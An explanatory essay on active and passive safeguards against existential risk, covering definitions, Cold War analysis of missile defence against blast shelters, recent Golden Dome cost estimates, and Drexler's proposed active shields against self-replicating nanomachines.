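# Active and passive safeguards against existential risk

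## What makes a safeguard active or passive

An active safeguard against an asteroid is to find it early and send a spacecraft to push it off course. A passive safeguard is to prepare shelters and stored food so that enough people survive the impact and the dark, cold years after it. Both kinds of safeguard are also possible against engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and machines that nobody has built yet, though the balance between them differs a good deal from case to case.

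The choice matters most for existential risks. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013) defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. Keeping a few thousand people alive is therefore only part of what a shelter must do, because a collapse from which humanity never recovers also counts as an existential catastrophe.

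The *hazard* is the event, agent or object that could do the harm, such as an asteroid, a virus or a missile, and does not include the people it could harm. An *active safeguard* acts on the hazard or its source by stopping, destroying, diverting or forbidding it. A *passive safeguard* leaves the hazard as it is and reduces the harm it does to those exposed.

The source of a hazard is the person or group behind it, if there is one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the example of a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. The virus is the hazard and the group is its source, and an active safeguard could target either one. Police could arrest the terrorists before the release, or health workers could stamp out the virus afterwards. Nobody is behind an asteroid, so an active safeguard can act only on the asteroid itself.

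The words come from military planning, where they still have almost this meaning. *Passive air missile defence*, from NATO's Integrated Air and Missile Defence Centre of Excellence (IAMD COE), defines passive defence as the physical protection of people, essential installations and equipment to minimise the effects of an attack. *The primacy of passive air defense*, from the Modern War Institute at the US military academy at West Point, adds the condition that the defender makes no attempt to destroy the threat. Hiding therefore counts as passive, because a unit that controls the radio and radar signals that would reveal its position does nothing to the missile. A Cold War study of American cities by the US Army's Operations Research Office (ORO) classed shelters as a passive part of an air defence system whose active and passive programmes competed for the same public funds. The engineer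 Eric Drexler later used the distinction in his writing on nanotechnology, where he contrasted fixed walls with "active shields".

### The main test, and two questions people confuse with it

Writers on existential risk have no agreed definition of active and passive measures, and many use other words for much the same contrast. The definitions above classify a measure by whether it acts on the hazard or its source. People tend to conflate this question with two others.

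The terms "active" and "passive" can blur two distinctions. The first is whether a measure is standing or triggered. A *standing measure* works continuously, with no detection or decision at the moment of danger. A *triggered measure* works only if someone or something detects the danger and sets it off in time. The second is whether it is a *coercive measure*, meaning that it works by constraining people who have not agreed to it. The two are easy to confuse because "active" suggests someone intervening, quite possibly by force, while "passive" suggests an object that stays in place. A raid on a weapons laboratory fits the first description and a sea wall fits the second, but many measures fit neither.

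A blast shelter is passive because it does nothing to the bomb, but it protects only the people who are inside when the bomb goes off. Without a warning and enough time to act on it, nobody will be inside. So a passive safeguard can depend on sensors, sirens and quick decisions as much as an interceptor missile does.

In DNA synthesis screening, firms that make DNA to order check each order against the sequences of dangerous pathogens and refuse any that match. This safeguard is active because it cuts off the hazard at its source, yet nobody has to raise an alarm to start it. It counts as standing because, unlike the blast shelter, it runs on every order without waiting for a warning. It is close to the border, though, because the software must still detect a dangerous order when it arrives, and it will miss sequences it doesn't recognise.

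A treaty under which states give up a class of weapon is also active, but it need not be coercive, because every party has agreed to it. Bostrom observes that giving up a dangerous line of research may require all states to join, since a single defector could cancel the benefit. This creates pressure to coerce states that refuse. A signatory state may also enforce the treaty against people who never agreed to it, such as the owner of a laboratory.

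Asteroid defence is the clearest case of an active measure that constrains nobody. Bostrom points out that any state with a space industry could build a system that protects the whole planet. Passive measures can involve a fair amount of force, as when a government orders people out of a danger zone or takes grain from unwilling farmers to fill a reserve.

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations, and a plausible measure exists for each.

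| Measure | Acts on the hazard or its source? | Standing or triggered? | Coercive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an asteroid off course | Yes: active | Triggered | No |
| Treaty giving up a class of weapon | Yes: active | Standing | No, among the states that sign |
| Law obliging firms to screen DNA orders | Yes: active | Standing | Yes |
| Military strike on a weapons laboratory | Yes: active | Triggered | Yes |
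| Blast shelter open to volunteers | No: passive | Triggered | No |
| Remote refuge with permanent residents | No: passive | Standing | No |
| Food reserve filled by a compulsory levy | No: passive | Standing | Yes |
| Compulsory evacuation | No: passive | Triggered | Yes |

Several of these entries depend on the details. Screening that firms adopt voluntarily isn't coercive, and a blast shelter with permanent residents needs no warning to protect them. Other measures fit more than one category. Bostrom thinks that some future dangers might require each state to monitor and regulate every significant group or individual on its territory. The monitoring would be standing, the arrests would be triggered, and both would be coercive.

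The first column is more consistent, but contagious disease is hard to classify by it because the people exposed to the hazard also carry it. A vaccine protects the person who receives it and, if it blocks transmission, slows the virus's spread to others. Probably the best rule is to classify a measure by what it does first, which makes the vaccine a passive safeguard with an active side effect. A campaign to eradicate a disease through vaccination is harder to classify, because stopping transmission is then the whole purpose rather than a side effect.

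### Other meanings of the same two words

Even military usage varies. The Department of Defense's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) defines "active defense" as limited offensive action and counterattacks that deny the enemy a contested area or position. This is much narrower than acting on a hazard, and would exclude both treaties and asteroid deflection, which involves no enemy.

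The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) tried to standardize nuclear engineers' vocabulary, and based its definition of passive safety on independence from outside help. A safety system needs a signal to start, a force to move it from its normal state to its protective one, and a way to keep working afterwards. A passive system supplies all of these itself, using gravity, natural convection, the properties of its materials or energy stored inside it. An active system needs some of them from outside.

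The IAEA recognises four degrees of passivity:

- In the strictest, nothing moves. The metal cladding around nuclear fuel is an example.
- In the next, only a fluid moves, as when water or air circulates because one part of it is hotter than another.
- In the third, mechanical parts may move too, such as one-way valves that pressure in the pipe pushes open.
- In the loosest, an outside signal may start the process, as long as the energy comes from a store such as a battery and no operator has to start it by hand. The IAEA's phrase for this is "passive execution/active initiation".

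Control rods that drop into a reactor core under gravity after a fail-safe circuit trips belong to the last group. By the main test they are an active safeguard, because they act on the hazard by shutting down the chain reaction, but a reactor designer calls them passive. A bunker with ventilators on mains power is a passive safeguard because it does not act on the bomb, but an engineer who followed the IAEA would class the ventilation as an active system. The nuclear distinction is closer to the one between standing and triggered measures, but it also takes account of dependence on outside power.

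An earlier draft of the IAEA consultants' definition described passive components as those with no moving parts and listed exceptions in a footnote. The group then argued about one-way valves, which some members did not want to call passive because they doubted that the valves were reliable enough. The consultants decided that the definition should depend on how a device works, regardless of its reliability. The same rule is worth following for existential risk, where writers can easily start using "active" to mean "reckless" or "serious".

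Passive devices have their own ways of failing. WENRA's *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018), a report by western Europe's nuclear regulators, noted that international standards still gave no clear definition of a passive system and described what can go wrong with one. Natural circulation depends on weak forces, so a pocket of gas that engineers could usually neglect in a pumped system may block it. A passive feature that starts when it shouldn't can also do serious damage, for instance by depressurising the reactor's primary circuit.

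Bostrom writes that people can already mitigate some small existential risks *directly*, with asteroids as his example, or *indirectly*, by building up resilience and reserves that would help in a range of extreme scenarios. This distinction comes close to active and passive, and the two match for his examples. But his indirect measures are also general, while a passive safeguard can be specific, such as a shelter that stops blast but not fallout. An active safeguard can also be general. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that restricting access to dangerous information could prevent many different attacks by malicious groups. Bostrom gives priority to improving the capacity to foresee the larger risks of later decades and coordinate against them, which fits neither category.

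He also argues that existential risk calls for a *proactive* approach, because no one would survive an extinction to learn from it. "Proactive" describes when people act, so a safeguard can be both proactive and passive, such as a refuge that people stock decades before any disaster.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, come at the subject from law and disaster studies, and write risk as a product:

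Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues define vulnerability as weaknesses within human systems that make people more likely to succumb, and exposure as the interface where hazard and vulnerability meet. An earthquake, in their example, becomes a risk only where buildings or institutions would give way (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure). Active safeguards act on the hazard, the first factor in the product, and passive safeguards act on vulnerability and exposure. The formula has no units and Liu and colleagues put no numbers into it, so it is more useful as a list of places to intervene than for calculation. They add that a few conceivable hazards, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable, are so extreme that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and only active safeguards could help.

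So far, Liu and colleagues' scheme fits the active/passive contrast well. But it also divides vulnerabilities into types and calls two of its types "passive" and "active", labels that describe how a vulnerability arose rather than what kind of safeguard would remedy it. A passive vulnerability exists because people failed to act, and an active one because they acted badly or insufficiently; the legal counterparts are omission and negligence. Liu and colleagues count the lack of an asteroid defence programme and the lack of public investment in refuges as passive vulnerabilities, but asteroid defence is an active safeguard and refuges are a passive one. Their table lists centralised, uniform electricity grids that a solar flare could bring down as an active vulnerability, although hardening the grids would be a passive safeguard.

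Liu and colleagues do have a matching pair of terms, *mitigation* for hazards and *adaptation* for vulnerabilities. But Bostrom uses "mitigate" for both, so the word's meaning depends on the author. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid the problem by sorting measures into prevention, response and resilience, based on the stage of the disaster at which they help, though they concede that the boundaries "aren't crisp".

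### Two hard cases

A company may decide not to develop a technology because it judges the technology too prone to catastrophic accidents. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include this among the ways to prevent accidents, preferably with a safer alternative in the technology's place. "Active" is an awkward word for a decision not to build something, but the IAEA's scheme offers another way to classify it. The scheme treats the removal of a hazard through basic design choices as a separate category, *inherent safety*. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else happens in it, so it needs no fire safeguard that could be called active or passive.

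Still, the main test clearly classes forgoing a technology as active, which seems right, because the decision acts on the source by determining whether the hazard exists at all. Like other active measures, it removes the need for shelter from that technology if it succeeds, and offers the people exposed no protection if it fails. The developer must have held back because of the danger, since a firm that never had the idea has not taken a safeguard. Where several developers could build the technology, one firm's restraint removes only that firm's contribution to the hazard. Restraint can also have serious drawbacks. On Bostrom's definition, a humanity that survives but never reaches technological maturity has suffered an existential catastrophe, which he calls permanent stagnation. Giving up one accident-prone machine comes nowhere near that, but giving up powerful technology in general might.

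Research that only reveals risks is harder to classify. Cataloguing asteroids neither deflects them nor feeds the survivors of an impact, so by the main test it is neither active nor passive. It supplies the detection that triggered measures of both kinds need, and the same orbit calculation could lead to a deflection mission or to an evacuation. Sometimes only one kind of measure is possible. Liu and colleagues list the lack of a supervolcano warning system among humanity's vulnerabilities. For now, such a system would serve only passive measures, because nobody can yet stop a supervolcano.

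Knowledge can nevertheless act fairly directly on a hazard that persists because people are unaware of it. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class dangers that many people create unknowingly as latent risks. Discovering the damage removes one reason the hazard persists, but this may not be enough, because people can carry on regardless, as they have with fossil fuels. Discovery can also make matters worse. Bostrom compares research to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might be a cheap and devastating technology with no effective defence against it. A scientist who published a full account of that technology to warn people would also be explaining how to create it.

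## Missile defence and blast shelters

During the Cold War the American government had to split a defence budget between interceptors and shelters, so analysts had a practical reason to compare active and passive safeguards in the same units. In *Active and Passive Defense*, Latter and Martinelli (1965) asked whether missiles that shoot down incoming warheads, shelters that protect people from the blast, or a mixture would save the most lives in a nuclear attack on the United States. They worked at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute with government sponsors, and wrote the paper as a chapter for a book on civil defence. Kent, in *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes similar work for the Pentagon. As a brigadier general, he spent most of a year comparing offensive weapons, interceptors, warning systems and fallout shelters as ways to limit the damage.

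Latter and Martinelli mainly favoured shelters. They thought an attacker could fairly cheaply cancel the effect of interceptors, but not of shelters outside dense cities.

### Why interception is hard

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) flies in three phases, and the defender has a different problem in each.

During the launch or boost phase, which lasts the few minutes that the rocket motors burn, the missile is slow, bright and fragile. Intercepting it then protects any target in the country, but the interceptor has to be close by, which means over or near enemy territory. BAMBI, the scheme that American planners had studied most, would have put interceptors on satellites. Because satellites keep moving, only a small fraction would be within reach of a launch site at any time, and Latter and Martinelli thought the system might need thousands. The attacker could also launch cheap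 infrared decoys to make the satellites waste their interceptors.

The midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space for about twenty minutes, is the longest, and a few ground bases can cover an entire country. Decoys make interception difficult in this phase because, without air resistance, a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a metal-coated balloon of the right shape gives the same radar echo. The attacker can also hide the warhead in a cloud of fine wires. A defender who can't tell which object is the warhead must shoot at all of them, using a large guided rocket for each.

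In the terminal phase, the atmosphere separates decoys from warheads by slowing the lighter decoys more, but this happens very late, since the whole phase lasts less than a minute. Nike Zeus, the first American system of this type, had to launch its ten-ton interceptors before the atmosphere had separated many decoys from the warheads, and nuclear explosions at high altitude could black out its radar. Its successor, Nike-X, added a fast-accelerating interceptor called Sprint that could be launched later, but waiting meant that the defender's own nuclear-armed interceptors would explode closer to the people they were protecting. An attacker could also explode warheads on the ground beyond the system's reach and let the wind carry fallout over the city, so Latter and Martinelli regarded fallout shelters as a necessary part of Nike-X.

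Even a missile defence that works may not be worth its cost. Latter and Martinelli judged a defence by its *exchange ratio*, the defender's cost divided by the attacker's cost of cancelling the defence. A ratio below one favours the defender. They expected Nike-X to cost millions of dollars for each object shot down, counting the radars, the computers and several interceptors per threatening object. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress in February 1965 that the offence probably had the advantage by a factor of about two or more. At a factor of two, the Soviet Union could cancel two dollars of American defence with one dollar of missiles and decoys. McNamara added that the United States might be rich enough to afford the disadvantage.

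### Why shelters win where people live far apart

Latter and Martinelli then asked whether an attacker could offset blast shelters in the same way. They assumed that warning would be too short for evacuation, so people would have to shelter near home or work. Each person's place in a shelter costs a certain amount, so the cost of sheltering a square mile rises with the number of people in it. The attacker's cost doesn't. A warhead of a given size destroys shelters of a given strength out to a fixed distance, however many people are inside them. So for each square mile:

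Exchange ratio = (shelter cost per person × people per square mile) ÷ attacker's cost per square mile

The ratio equals one at a critical density:

Critical density = attacker's cost per square mile ÷ shelter cost per person

Below that density, the shelters cost less than the missiles needed to destroy them.

Suppose shelter costs $300 per person and the attacker must spend $3 million to destroy the shelters in one square mile (both prices are invented). The critical density is then $3 million ÷ $300, or 10,000 people per square mile.

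| Place (invented) | People per square mile | Cost of shelters | Cost of destroying them | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 2,000 | $0.6 million | $3 million | 0.2 |
| Suburb | 5,000 | $1.5 million | $3 million | 0.5 |
| Central city | 25,000 | $7.5 million | $3 million | 2.5 |

Stronger shelters raise the critical density, because each warhead destroys them over a smaller area. Latter and Martinelli believed that shelters cost roughly the same whatever blast pressure they were built to withstand, up to 100 pounds per square inch (psi), so there was little reason to build weaker ones. If the shelters in the example were so weak that the attacker could destroy a square mile of them for $1 million, the critical density would fall to about 3,300.

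Latter and Martinelli roughly estimated the critical density for 100 psi shelters at 10,000 people per square mile. About 150 million Americans lived in places below that density and 30 million in places above it. They concluded that shelters were the better choice for the 150 million if the government could have only one kind of defence. They found neither kind satisfactory for the 30 million, because the attacker could offset either one for less than the defence cost.

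The critical density falls in proportion to the cost of a warhead, which probably dropped when both superpowers later built missiles that carry several warheads each. Spreading people out helps the defender. *Military Technology and the Survival of Cities*, a comparable cost study, found that some dispersal of the urban population, combined with fallout shelters, would be more cost-effective than blast shelters or active defences. This fits the RAND calculation well, though moving a city's population takes far longer than digging shelters for it.

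### Combining the two in dense cities

Latter and Martinelli proposed both interceptors and blast shelters for the 30 million, because each weakens the attacker's best response to the other. If a city has only shelters, the attacker needs no decoys and can fill the missile with nuclear warheads. If it has only interceptors, the attacker can use much of the payload for decoys, since even a small warhead will kill people who have no shelter. If it has both, the missile has to carry convincing decoys and large warheads, with less room for each than the attacker would like.

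They measured this by the number of missiles an attacker must use for each person killed. Let M<sub>a</sub> be that number when the whole budget goes to active defence, and M<sub>p</sub> the number when it all goes to shelters. They found that when the same budget is divided well between the two, the number is roughly the sum, M<sub>a</sub> + M<sub>p</sub>. The interaction between the two defences raises it above what one might expect from a mixed budget, which is a value between M<sub>a</sub> and M<sub>p</sub>.

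The gain from combining the two defences depends on how close M<sub>p</sub> and M<sub>a</sub> are. It is greatest when they are equal, where the combination achieves twice what either defence does alone. In thinly populated areas, M<sub>p</sub> is so much larger than M<sub>a</sub> that adding interceptors makes almost no difference. In big cities the two may be comparable, and a gain of up to a factor of two would offset much of the attacker's advantage there.

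Shelters also make interception easier. If people on the ground have some protection from blast and heat, the defender can let warheads come lower before intercepting them, which gives the atmosphere more time to separate the warheads from the decoys.

With a budget of tens of billions of dollars, Latter and Martinelli divided the population into three groups:

- About 90 million people in rural areas and small towns would get fallout shelters only, because attacking them directly would waste missiles.
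- About 60 million in the suburbs would also get blast shelters, of between 10 and 100 psi, so that they became no more attractive as targets than the small towns.
- The 30 million in central cities would get fallout shelters, blast shelters and interceptors. The active share of spending would rise with density to a maximum of 25 to 50 per cent in the New York area, depending on cost assumptions.

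Latter and Martinelli warned readers not to take these figures literally. The results were "terribly sensitive" to technical inputs, many of them unknown. The worst unknowns concerned active defence: how much an effective decoy weighs, what Soviet warheads were like, and how the system would perform in a war that nobody could rehearse. Blast shelters up to about 100 psi needed only ordinary engineering, and Latter and Martinelli considered this greater certainty a further reason to prefer shelters, apart from cost. They also calculated that if engineers could build 500 psi shelters for $500 a person, the best share of the budget to spend on active defence would be negligible everywhere, even in New York and even with a budget of $30 to $40 billion.

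The calculation covers only the attack itself. Neither shelters nor interceptors replace the harvests that a large nuclear war could destroy.

### Reasons to keep some interceptors

Latter and Martinelli's calculation assumed that only lives counted, that the Soviets struck first with a well-planned attack, and that people had enough warning to take cover. Relaxing any of these assumptions strengthens the case for interceptors, and Latter and Martinelli did not conclude that the government should spend everything on shelters.

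Shelters don't protect the houses and factories that survivors would need. Latter and Martinelli saw no good way to quantify this drawback, because doing so would mean weighing buildings against lives.

Attacks may also be small or badly planned, for instance if they come from a minor nuclear power or from a Soviet force already hit by an American strike. Interceptors might then stop every warhead, while a country with only shelters would still lose some people and much property. Latter and Martinelli thought midcourse defence could substantially protect the whole country against unsophisticated attacks for a few billion dollars.

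An attack without warning is the worst case for shelters. Interceptors on constant alert could shoot down the first missiles and give people time to reach cover, because an automatic system can respond much sooner than people can.

Lastly, bomber defences need protection from missiles, since an attacker could otherwise destroy them and send in the bombers afterwards.

Latter and Martinelli said that no calculation could settle how much weight to give these points. They suggested putting most of the money into blast shelters and dividing the rest between a midcourse system for the whole country and a small amount of terminal defence for the most populous cities. This seems a sensible reading of their evidence, because their calculation assumed a large, sophisticated attack, against which active defence is weakest, and left out the small or unexpected attacks against which it is strongest.

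### Do defences provoke more missiles?

The exchange ratio gives the cost of an attacker's response to missile defence. Critics worry that the attacker will actually respond, leaving both sides poorer and more heavily armed. According to Walsh's history of American strategic defence, the growing number of Soviet missiles threatened to overwhelm any American system by the late 1960s, and trying to keep pace risked an arms race that neither side could control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty followed in 1972 and allowed each superpower only limited defences against ICBMs. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

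The other worry is that a defence makes it more tempting to strike first. A system that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles an enemy had left after being hit. Latter and Martinelli argue for keeping interceptors partly because they work better against a damaged Soviet force, but this would also alarm Moscow. The American Physical Society's report *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) applies this reasoning to China. It estimates that planned American interceptors would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike, which gives China a reason to build more missiles.

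Supporters reply that defences can make attacks less likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that they deter attacks and give leaders time and options in a crisis. Latter and Martinelli hoped that the Soviet Union would not respond to an American defence by adding missiles, and thought both countries might be better off if it strengthened its own defences instead. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Defending America*, points out that the United States left the ABM Treaty to build a limited defence against states such as North Korea, and that later administrations largely kept to that aim. The Obama administration chose not to develop defences against Russia or China because it expected both to become more cooperative. American restraint, if it was real, did not prevent the later Russian and Chinese build-ups.

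Whatever the motives behind a missile defence system, a rival's planners have to consider what it could do later. The American Physical Society's group notes that major weapons take a decade or more to develop and must then stay useful for another decade, so planners look twenty years ahead and tend to assume the worst. The evidence that rivals build weapons in response is uneven. President Putin has presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as answers to American missile defence. China's new missile silos are more ambiguous evidence, because fear of an American first strike would justify them even if the United States had no interceptors.

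The objection applies to shelters to some extent, since a country that could shelter its population might fear retaliation less. But shelters cannot shoot down a rival's surviving missiles, and by the 1965 figures, offsetting them with more warheads would cost the rival more than the shelters had cost to build in most of the country.

### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, is the only system now deployed to protect the continental United States from ICBMs. It destroyed its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests between 1999 and 2024. An American Physical Society group describes the tests as scripted, and as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. In tests with decoys, the designers made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor beforehand to tell them apart by that difference.

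A defender can improve on a 55 per cent success rate by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each shot had an independent 55 per cent chance, four shots would stop a warhead about 96 per cent of the time. Against ten warheads, with four interceptors fired at each, there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one got through. The shots probably aren't independent, however. If all four interceptors share a design fault, or all home in on the same decoy balloon, the extra three add nothing.

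Decoys remain the main problem. The system's operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead, so 44 interceptors are enough for about ten objects. A single missile carrying ten convincing balloons could exhaust the supply. An attacker can also put the real warhead inside a balloon, so that decoys don't have to look exactly like a warhead. During re-entry, the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so. The physicists conclude that American defences are unlikely to be reliable within fifteen years even against North Korea. They did not assess defences against the larger forces of Russia and China.

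The Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 version of this study, as Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reported. The Pentagon's testing office has said that the system has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, and the physicists accept that it may have some ability against the simplest threats. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good North Korea's decoys are, which isn't publicly known. The physicists think the techniques are well understood and within North Korea's reach. Their engineering argument is good, but it doesn't show that North Korea has used these techniques.

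President Trump ordered the much more ambitious Golden Dome programme in January 2025. Moric's (2025) critical article, *Dome of Delusion*, describes the goal as defence against ballistic, hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles from major powers as well as smaller states. The programme's most expensive element would revive BAMBI's idea of using interceptors in orbit to hit missiles during the boost phase.

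The American Physical Society's group calculated that the United States would need at least 400 interceptors in orbit to have one in range of a single North Korean Hwasong-15, a liquid-fuelled missile, and about 4,000 for ten launched together. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns out in about 170 seconds instead of 289, which raises the figures to 1,600 and 16,000. These figures assume that the system fires almost automatically. Allowing thirty seconds for a decision would raise the number needed against ten Hwasong-18s to about 36,000. An attacker could add another missile to the salvo for about $20 million, and the group estimated that matching it would cost the defender around a thousand times as much.

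The physicists acknowledged that cheaper commercial rockets might cut the defender's costs by a factor of ten or more. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) makes this look unlikely, because the satellites themselves are the expensive part of the space layer. It assumes that launch prices will fall below today's, to $500 a kilogram, and finds that launches would then make up less than 5 per cent of the layer's cost. According to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the 7,800 interceptors would cost an average of $22 million each. They would last about five years, so the country would need roughly 30,000 over two decades. The space layer would account for $743 billion of the total cost of about $1.2 trillion and could engage ten missiles at once.

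Dividing $743 billion by ten gives about $74 billion per missile, nearly 4,000 times the physicists' price for an ICBM. The comparison is crude because it sets a twenty-year cost against a purchase price, and an average cost against the cost of one more missile. But even if the ratio is a hundred times too high, the attacker still has an advantage of nearly 40 to one, compared with the two to one that McNamara reported for terminal defence. His reply that a rich country can afford to outspend its enemy is much less persuasive at these ratios.

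The cost of missile defence depends heavily on what the system is for. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) stresses that assumptions about the threat determine the number of interceptors and therefore the cost. The Congressional Budget Office priced one illustrative design because the administration had not published its own. The official estimate for Golden Dome is about $185 billion. Michael Guetlein, the general in charge, told Congress in April 2026 that the technology exists but nobody yet knows whether it will work at scale and at an affordable price. He said the Pentagon would not start production if the price was too high, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

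The budget analysts also expected a full Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the $1.2 trillion system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* reports that, according to the same study, the system might deter small attacks but encourage large ones, because only a large one could get through.

Both studies support Latter and Martinelli's doubts about interceptors, and the space-based figures are far worse than they needed to assume. Neither study estimates the cost of blast shelters, so the shelter side of the 1965 comparison still rests on 1965 estimates of shelter costs, warheads and where Americans live.

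## Walls and active shields against self-replicating machines

An attacker has to pay for every missile warhead but might have to build only one self-replicating machine. A defence that destroyed all but one of the copies might achieve nothing. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed "active shields" against such machines because he thought fixed walls would eventually fail. Nobody has built either the machines or the shields, so the arguments about them rest on physics, biology and analogy.

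Drexler expected engineers to develop *assemblers*, molecular machines that build objects atom by atom. An assembler that could also copy itself would be a *replicator*. Bacteria are replicators too, but engineers could use better materials than evolution has found. Artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s might crowd out real plants and cover the land with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that could eat almost anything might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. People who followed the subject called this the "gray goo problem". Drexler pointed out that devastating the Earth with nuclear weapons would take masses of hardware and rare isotopes, while a single speck of ordinary elements could be enough to start a gray goo disaster.

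He worried about deliberate use as well as accidents. A state with replicators could produce huge numbers of conventional weapons within days, or make programmable germs.

### Tactics that buy time

In chapter 11 Drexler supposes that a well-meaning "leading force", probably controlled by one or more governments, develops assemblers first. He argues that dangerous replicators will be far simpler to design than systems that can stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Building the defences would also require assemblers. Dangerous replicators would therefore become possible before the defences did, and Drexler thinks that even vigorous preparation could not eliminate this gap.

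He thought accidents would be fairly easy to prevent in the meantime. The leading force could keep replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. It could also design them to die outside, by limiting the number of copies each could make or by making them depend on synthetic "vitamins" that don't exist in nature. They would not necessarily evolve either, because random changes make most computer programs stop working and would probably do the same to replicators that ran on similar instructions.

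Theft and deliberate misuse are harder to prevent because they involve intelligent opponents. Drexler suggested three tactics:

- *Limited assemblers* would make houses, computers or rocket engines, but not weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. If people could already have most of what they wanted, fewer of them would have a reason to steal an unrestricted assembler or develop their own.
- *Sealed assembler laboratories* would let scientists experiment freely. Each would be about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors and a diamond shell would surround it, and any attempt to break in would set off a charge hot enough to destroy everything inside. Designs could leave as information, and the public could review their safety before anyone programmed a limited assembler to make them.
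- *Hidden records* would make the first step hard to repeat. The leading force would destroy its notes on the crude protein machines that had built the first assemblers, which it would no longer need.

Drexler called these delaying tactics because someone would eventually develop assemblers independently. He thought that only detailed, totalitarian policing of the whole world could prevent this indefinitely, which would be about as dangerous as the assemblers themselves.

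All these measures are active safeguards, even the laboratory walls, which confine the hazard. In arguing for shields, Drexler argues against passive walls, the kind people hide behind.

### Why Drexler thought walls were brittle

If untrustworthy replicators will eventually exist, people could shelter from them behind walls or move far away. Drexler called both methods "brittle", since replicators might breach the wall or cross the distance and cause complete disaster. He accepted that engineers could build walls that would stop small replicators, but not walls that would stop large-scale, organised malice.

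This seems right, and the duration of the threat is a further reason. A shelter against fallout or an asteroid impact has to work only until the fallout decays or the dust settles, but replicators that lived on sunlight would still be outside a century later. A refuge with a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year (an invented figure) would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a hundred years. A breach would also be worse than a cracked wall in a blast shelter, because whatever got in could multiply. Even if the refuge held, survivors would have no living world to return to.

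Several independent refuges would help, and very distant ones might help a good deal. The novelist John Robert Marlow was more hopeful than Drexler about escape. In *The Superswarm Option* (2004), he called colonising other worlds the surest path to survival. But he expected nanotechnology to make the colonies feasible, so they too would arrive after the danger had begun.

Drexler's alternative to walls was tiny machines that would act somewhat like white blood cells, finding dangerous replicators and destroying them. He called this an *active shield*, "to distinguish it from a fixed wall". The shield would be triggered automatically. To develop one, engineers and hobbyists would compete inside sealed laboratories, some designing threats and others designing shields. The best shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space.

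### Would a shield work?

Drexler's main evidence comes from biology. Cells use enzymes and antibodies against viruses, and animals use white blood cells against bacteria. After a billion years of this arms race, the defences still work well enough for life to continue, so he saw no reason why assemblers should give attackers a permanent advantage.

He conceded that such defences often fail, and this is a bigger problem for the analogy than he allowed. A species can survive the death of many of its members, and the survivors pass on better defences. There is only one biosphere, so a planetary shield could not improve through failure in this way. A germ that kills all its hosts dies out too, which limits how deadly germs can remain, but a replicator that could live on almost anything would face no such limit. The immune system shows that molecular machines can find and destroy other molecular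 machines, but not that they can do so every time.

Drexler also argued that defenders have general advantages, such as prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies. An immune system that recognises a germ can mobilise the whole body's resources. But as Drexler noted of his own examples, these advantages require a defence that is already in place, and there would be no such defence during the dangerous interval.

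Drexler's boldest argument was that automated engineering might make it possible to build a reliable shield against every physically possible threat. If automated systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, they would do a million years of ordinary engineering in one year. Some testing would not speed up as much, though, because a trial of a shield across an Earthlike environment takes as long as the self-replicating machines need to spread through it. An enemy with the same engineering systems would also have a million years' worth of designs.

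The head start is useful only if rivals don't share it. Drexler admitted that he could not predict who would win an open-ended arms race between powers with replicators. He expected the leading force to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage first and, if the outcome of a race was in doubt, to use it to stop any opponent from catching up. The shield would then act like a police force, facing only what an attacker could gather in secret within the protected territory. Much of the case for shields therefore assumes that the political problem of rival powers has already been solved, which makes the technical problem far easier.

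### Who would be allowed to build it

In chapter 12, Drexler turns to politics, starting with attempts to stop the technology altogether. He argues that researchers who held back would leave the work to others. A ban in one country or alliance would give the lead to another, perhaps a more repressive one. A worldwide ban would have to separate permitted from forbidden research, but modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic weapons in laboratories that could be anywhere.

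He also rejected suppression by force. One power would have to conquer and occupy its nuclear-armed rivals, then watch the whole world forever while restraining its own research. If its vigilance failed, the threat would emerge in a world where nobody had been free to work openly on shields.

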